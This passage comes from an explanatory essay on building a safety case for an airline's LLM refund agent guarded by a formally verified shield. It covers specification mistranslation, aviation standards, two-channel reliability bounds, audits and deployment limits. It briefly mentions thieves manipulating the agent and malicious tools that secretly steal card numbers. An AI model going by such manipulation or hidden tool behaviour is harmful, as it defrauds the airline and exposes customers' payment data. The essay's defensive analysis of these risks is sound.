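| The shield's inputs are truthful, and no call avoids it | Access controls, checks of database records, attempts to get around the shield | The agent can reach the payment system through a command line |

Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, describe a shorter version with two claims: the specification does not imply relevant hazards, and the design satisfies the specification. For an agent, it helps to split the first claim, because the translator has to correct a faulty specification, while the managers have to correct a faulty policy.

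The claim about blocking covers only actions that the policy requires, such as the account freeze, because blocking those can do the most harm. Since the shield cannot make the agent freeze the account, the safety case needs another component for rule 3, such as a payment system that freezes the account automatically when someone reports fraud.

The claim about inputs also has to cover the tools. Ravindran and Deochake consider tools whose descriptions look harmless but whose code does something else, and treat every description as untrusted. If the airline's refund tool also saved customers' card numbers to an outside server, the shield could apply every rule correctly and still let the theft happen.

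Suppose the airline's managers put the doubt about the five claims, in the order of the table, at 0.1%, 5%, 2%, 4% and 3%. The claims may fail for related reasons, so the managers can't combine these figures as if they were independent. But the probability that at least one claim is false cannot be lower than the largest doubt or higher than the sum:

> 5% ≤ total doubt ≤ 14.1%

Further work on the proof could remove at most 0.1 percentage points. The airline would achieve much more by putting the same effort into validation or hazard analysis.

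### Why the proof is no evidence for the translation

The most likely mistake in such a safety case is a sentence like "The shield is formally verified, so no refund above $200 goes out without approval or a cancelled flight." This uses the proof as evidence that the specification allows nothing the policy forbids. But evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to exist when the claim is true than when it is false. LeanGuard's soundness theorem holds for every policy, so the airline would have the same proof whether the threshold was 200 or 2000. If the managers' doubt about the specification was 5% before they saw the proof, it should be the same afterwards:

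> P(too loose | proof) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 5%

Validation can change that figure. Suppose a set of tests exposes 80% of specifications that are too loose and never raises a false alarm. A specification that is too loose then passes with probability 0.2, and a correct one always passes:

> P(too loose | tests passed) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 1%

A subtler version of the mistake is to argue that rules are more likely to be right because they are written formally. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, accept that many teams have found errors while formalizing their requirements, but regard the general claim as an untested hypothesis. The benefit might come from the precision of the notation, from simply restating the requirements, or from the expertise, effort and automation that usually accompany formalization.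 If a language model drafts the airline's rules overnight, much of the human expertise and effort may be missing.

Numerical scoring can hide the same error. Graydon and Holloway describe a technique that calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and in its proof. With equal weights, 50% confidence in the specification and 100% confidence in the proof give 75%. The correct figure is at most 50%, because the specification and the proof must both be right. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence and found that nine could give implausible results, including good scores that concealed missing evidence.

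### What engineering standards require

Aircraft makers face a similar problem when they use formal methods to show that flight software meets its requirements. The relevant guidance is DO-333, which the US standards body RTCA adopted in 2011 as a supplement to its main standard for airborne software. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) sets out the draft wording of DO-333. If someone translates a requirement into formal notation, review or analysis should demonstrate that the result is "a conservative representation of the informal requirement".

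In the draft described by Joyce (2011) in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a representation is conservative if whatever is true of it is also true of the original. Analysis may then produce "pessimistic results but never unsound ones". For a shield, this means that any history satisfying the formal rules must also satisfy the policy, which is the missing premise F ⊆ P. Aviation guidance thus treats this premise as something to establish by means other than the proof.

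Joyce illustrates the idea with a controller that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer leaves out y to simplify the formal model. One such model implies that after z switches the power off, it stays off until the next x. That is false of the real controller, because y can also switch the power on.

The draft gives less help with showing that a representation is conservative. Joyce writes that it isn't clear what evidence would be acceptable, and the draft warns that review may be difficult if the gap between the two texts is large. Cofer (2012), in *Formal Methods and DO 178C*, describes a cockpit display project at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, where the team stored each English requirement next to its formal version and independent reviewers compared the two. Automated analysis of 563 formal properties found 98 errors in the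 software models, but Cofer doesn't say how many mistranslations the reviewers found or missed.

Brown and colleagues also warn that proving every listed requirement does not show that the list is complete, so in the draft they ask for a separate check of completeness. For the airline, this would mean going through the policy clause by clause and recording which rule covers each clause, or why none does.

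Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, reduce the requirements of many standards to "4+1" principles:

- Principle 1: software safety requirements must address the ways in which software can contribute to hazards.
- Principle 2: the intent of those requirements must survive as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
- Principle 3: the software must satisfy the requirements.
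- Principle 4: engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behavior of the software.
- Principle 4+1: confidence in all of this must match the software's contribution to risk.

LeanGuard's proof is evidence for Principle 3, but a mistranslation violates Principle 2. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this kind of violation with the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw. The Airbus A320 was not supposed to deploy its spoilers or thrust reversers in the air, and engineers turned this requirement into detailed conditions. In simplified form, the spoilers could deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met.

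The pilots had banked the plane to the right for an expected crosswind, so it touched down with weight on only one side. The runway was so wet that the wheel on the ground slid instead of spinning up. Without weight on both sides or a spinning wheel, the software followed its specification and kept both braking systems off, and the pilots couldn't override it. The plane ran off the runway and two people died.

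In shield terms, this was an over-restrictive error. The detailed rule prevented braking in the air, as intended, but also blocked it on the ground, where the crew needed it. A safety case that checked only for forbidden actions would have missed this, so the airline's case has a separate claim about blocking required actions.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, including those caused by an insufficient specification. Loba and colleagues explain that such hazards persist because designers cannot foresee everything a vehicle will meet on public roads, so their requirements, and the tests derived from them, are incomplete. Careful development can reduce the risk but never eliminate it. The airline's policy has the same weakness, since customers will make requests that nobody considered. No comparable standard seems to exist yet for language-model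 agents, but the airline can apply the requirements about intent and conservative representation without much change.

### A shield that is possibly perfect

The managers' 5% doubt is the probability that the specification has any gap, whereas a failure rate is the share of requests that go wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to combine the two in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

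Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim it was flawless, so its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

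Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if both fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Then:

> P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that the simple system is imperfect doesn't change the probability that the complex one fails on a particular demand. Multiplying failure rates would be a mistake for two ordinary systems, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

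The agent and the shield form a similar pair for prohibitions. A forbidden payment goes out only if the agent proposes it and the shield allows it. If the agent proposes one in 2% of requests and there is a 5% chance that the shield has a gap, the bound on forbidden payments is 0.1% of requests. Legitimate refunds are more likely to fail with this arrangement, because either the agent or the shield can stop them.

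The reasoning still applies when the fault is in the specification. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, not as agreement with a written specification, because detailed requirements are often wrong. A shield that flawlessly enforces a mistranslated threshold of 2000 is therefore imperfect. The proof can help lower p<sub>B</sub> by removing doubt about the evaluator, but p<sub>B</sub> still includes the doubt about the translation.

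It is much harder to believe that a whole usage policy has been translated perfectly. LeanGuard's specification has 45 rules. If each had an independent 1% chance of allowing something forbidden, the chance of at least one gap would be about 36%. Once someone finds a gap, p<sub>B</sub> is 1 until the airline corrects the specification, and the bound is no better than the agent's failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the assumption to a "quasi-perfect" system in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a specification without the approval rule is not close to perfect, because it fails on every request that needs the rule.

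The airline can make a more credible claim about one critical property, such as "no refund above $1,000 without a supervisor's approval", because staff can examine it in many ways and a solver can search for violations. The managers might then reasonably assign a low p<sub>B</sub> to that property without claiming the same for the other rules.

The bound also assumes that demands are random, but a thief chooses them deliberately. A thief who has learned to manipulate the agent can push its failure rate toward 100%, which raises the bound for that thief's requests from 0.1% toward 5%.

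### When the agent and the shield misread the same clause

Littlewood and Rushby identify one sound reason why doubts about the two systems might be linked, which is that both could share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. They add a term C for the probability of a shared fault and assume, again pessimistically, that such a fault makes both systems fail on every demand:

> P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

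British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for such shared faults, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest using that limit as the value of C. The airline can't use that value if the language model that runs the agent also translated the policy. With C at 1%, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1% of requests, and the shared fault accounts for roughly nine tenths of the new bound.

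Assuming failure on every request is too pessimistic for one misread clause, but a more realistic example leads to a similar conclusion. In the earlier case, the agent skips approval for 5% of the refunds that need it, and the translation has a 10% chance of losing the approval rule. Suppose a misleading clause causes both mistakes. The agent skips approval 41% of the time if the translation lost the rule and 1% if it didn't, which is still 5% on average.

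| | Independent mistakes | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips approval, on average | 5% | 5% |
| Translation loses the rule | 10% | 10% |
| Unapproved payments among refunds that need approval | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Share of the agent's breaches that the shield prevents | 90% | 18% |

Measured separately, the agent and the shield each look as good in the second column as in the first. But in the second column, the shield mostly catches the agent's random lapses and lets through the breaches caused by misreading the clause.

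The safety case should not count the agent and the shield as independent safeguards unless the airline has evidence that their errors differ. Another company's model may misread the policy in the same way when translating it, so having refund staff write the expected verdicts from their own knowledge of the policy would help more. The airline could also set a payment limit directly in its payment system, independently of the translation.

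### What 300 allowed actions without a violation establish

An audit can measure part of the risk directly. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 allowed actions at random, compares each with the usage policy and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample without violations would occur only 5% of the time:

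> (1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.99%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. If the reviewer had found one violation, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

| Actions reviewed, no violations | 95% upper bound | Work at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 45 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

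For an airline that pays 10,000 refunds a month, a bound of 1% still allows about 100 violations. At $1,500 each, they would cost $150,000.

The bound can also be much weaker for the actions that matter most. If one refund in twenty exceeds $200, a random sample of 300 refunds contains about 15 that large. Finding no violations among those 15 gives an upper bound of 18% on the violation rate for large refunds. The airline should sample large refunds separately and in greater numbers.

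Littlewood and Rushby's two conditions for valid statistical testing also apply to the audit. The cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and the method of judging them must be sound. If the reviewer notices only 80% of violations, the bound rises from about 1% to 1.2%. If the reviewer is a language model that misreads the approval clause the same way the agent does, the audit provides no bound on violations of that clause.

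The condition about real use fails when behavior changes. A sample from March provides little information about April if a thief discovers a gap on April 1. Seasonal travel or a strike that cancels hundreds of flights can have the same effect without any bad intent.

The audit also measures the agent and the shield together, so it isn't direct evidence about the specification. If the current agent never proposes a large refund without approval, the audit finds no violations even when the approval rule is missing. The audit's bound no longer applies once the airline installs a new model, even if the specification stays the same.

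### The dispute over probabilities and safety cases

Critics can accept the audit's arithmetic and still reject the managers' 5% doubt about the specification. An audit counts many actions, but there is only one specification, which either has a gap or doesn't. The 5% is a degree of belief, and Littlewood and Rushby say the same of the numbers in their own model. Graydon and Holloway report that proponents of confidence calculations usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of testing the method. The main experiment they found involved 31 master's students, and its designers may have used the same data to adjust and test the method. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

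Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, has a broader objection. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one problem she sees is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

The usual example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" because it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Calling a shield "verified" could lead the people writing its safety case to do the same.

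Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* disagrees, reporting that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment in safety-case and civil-aviation proceedings, with no sign of systematic bias among assessors. That is one person's experience, and it concerns the assessors more than the people who write the arguments.

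The airline has to judge the risk of a wrong specification, even if critics call its estimate guesswork, because turning on the agent means acting as if that risk is acceptable. If the safety case doesn't state a figure, readers may treat the risk as zero. Stating one, such as 5%, lets them challenge the estimate and ask why it isn't 20%.

The airline can also base the estimate on experience. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* does this with the operating records of earlier, similar systems. Suppose the airline's team has translated 40 policies by the same process and later found that two of the translations allowed something the policy forbade. The observed rate is 5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 15%. Even the upper bound may be too low, because errors that allow too much often go unnoticed.

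On balance, the defenders are right that the safety case should include the doubt, and the critics are right that a calculated total should not decide whether the airline uses the agent. Rough figures are enough to show that validation deserves more work than the proof, which would still be true if the 5% were really 2% or 20%. But they are too rough to justify a rule such as "deploy if total confidence exceeds 95%". The airline can reduce confirmation bias by paying someone outside the project to find defeaters and by recording every defeater the team could not answer.

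### Keeping the case valid after deployment

A safety case describes the system at a particular time. When something changes, the airline has to reopen the claims that depended on it.

| Change | What the airline has to reassess |
|---|---|
| Managers amend the usage policy | Both claims about the specification, and the hazard analysis |
| Someone edits a formal rule | Both claims about the specification |
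| The airline adds or updates a tool | Both claims about the specification, the hazard analysis, and the claim about inputs and access |
| The airline replaces the agent's model | The audit's bound, and any assumption that the agent and the shield make different mistakes |
| An audit finds a forbidden action that the shield allowed | The claim that the specification allows nothing forbidden, and the claim about inputs |

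LeanGuard's proof survives all of these changes, so it can stay valid while much of the remaining safety case goes out of date.

Software can help track such changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case for a nuclear inspection robot in which monitors reopen a claim if the robot's sensors violate an assumption or confidence falls below a threshold. The team has built the part that regenerates the argument whenever the formal specification or its verification results change. That trigger would miss the airline's most important case, in which managers amend the English policy and nobody changes the formal rules. The airline should therefore record the clause and version that each rule translates, and reopen the claim whenever the clause changes.

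Staff should continue to review samples of both blocked and allowed actions, starting with any blocked action that was meant to stop a loss. If the airline reviews 300 allowed actions a month and finds no violations for a year, the sample of 3,600 gives an upper bound of about 0.08% on the violation rate among allowed actions. But the airline can combine the months only if the policy, the rules, the tools, the agent and the customers' behavior have stayed much the same, and it must restart the count after a major change.

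Until it has enough evidence, the airline can limit how much a mistake could cost. For example, it could hold each refund for 24 hours, require a person to release any payment above $200, and cap the agent's total refunds at $10,000 a day. With that cap, a gap that staff discover within a week costs at most $70,000 in refunds, whatever probability the managers assigned to it. The payment system should enforce these limits, because a limit written into the formal specification could contain the same kind of error as the other rules.

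The limits should apply to actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money to an outside account. They should not delay a freeze, which staff can lift the next day if the fraud report was false. As long as the audits find no violations, the airline can raise the cap in steps, and it can lower the cap again whenever it changes the policy or a tool.
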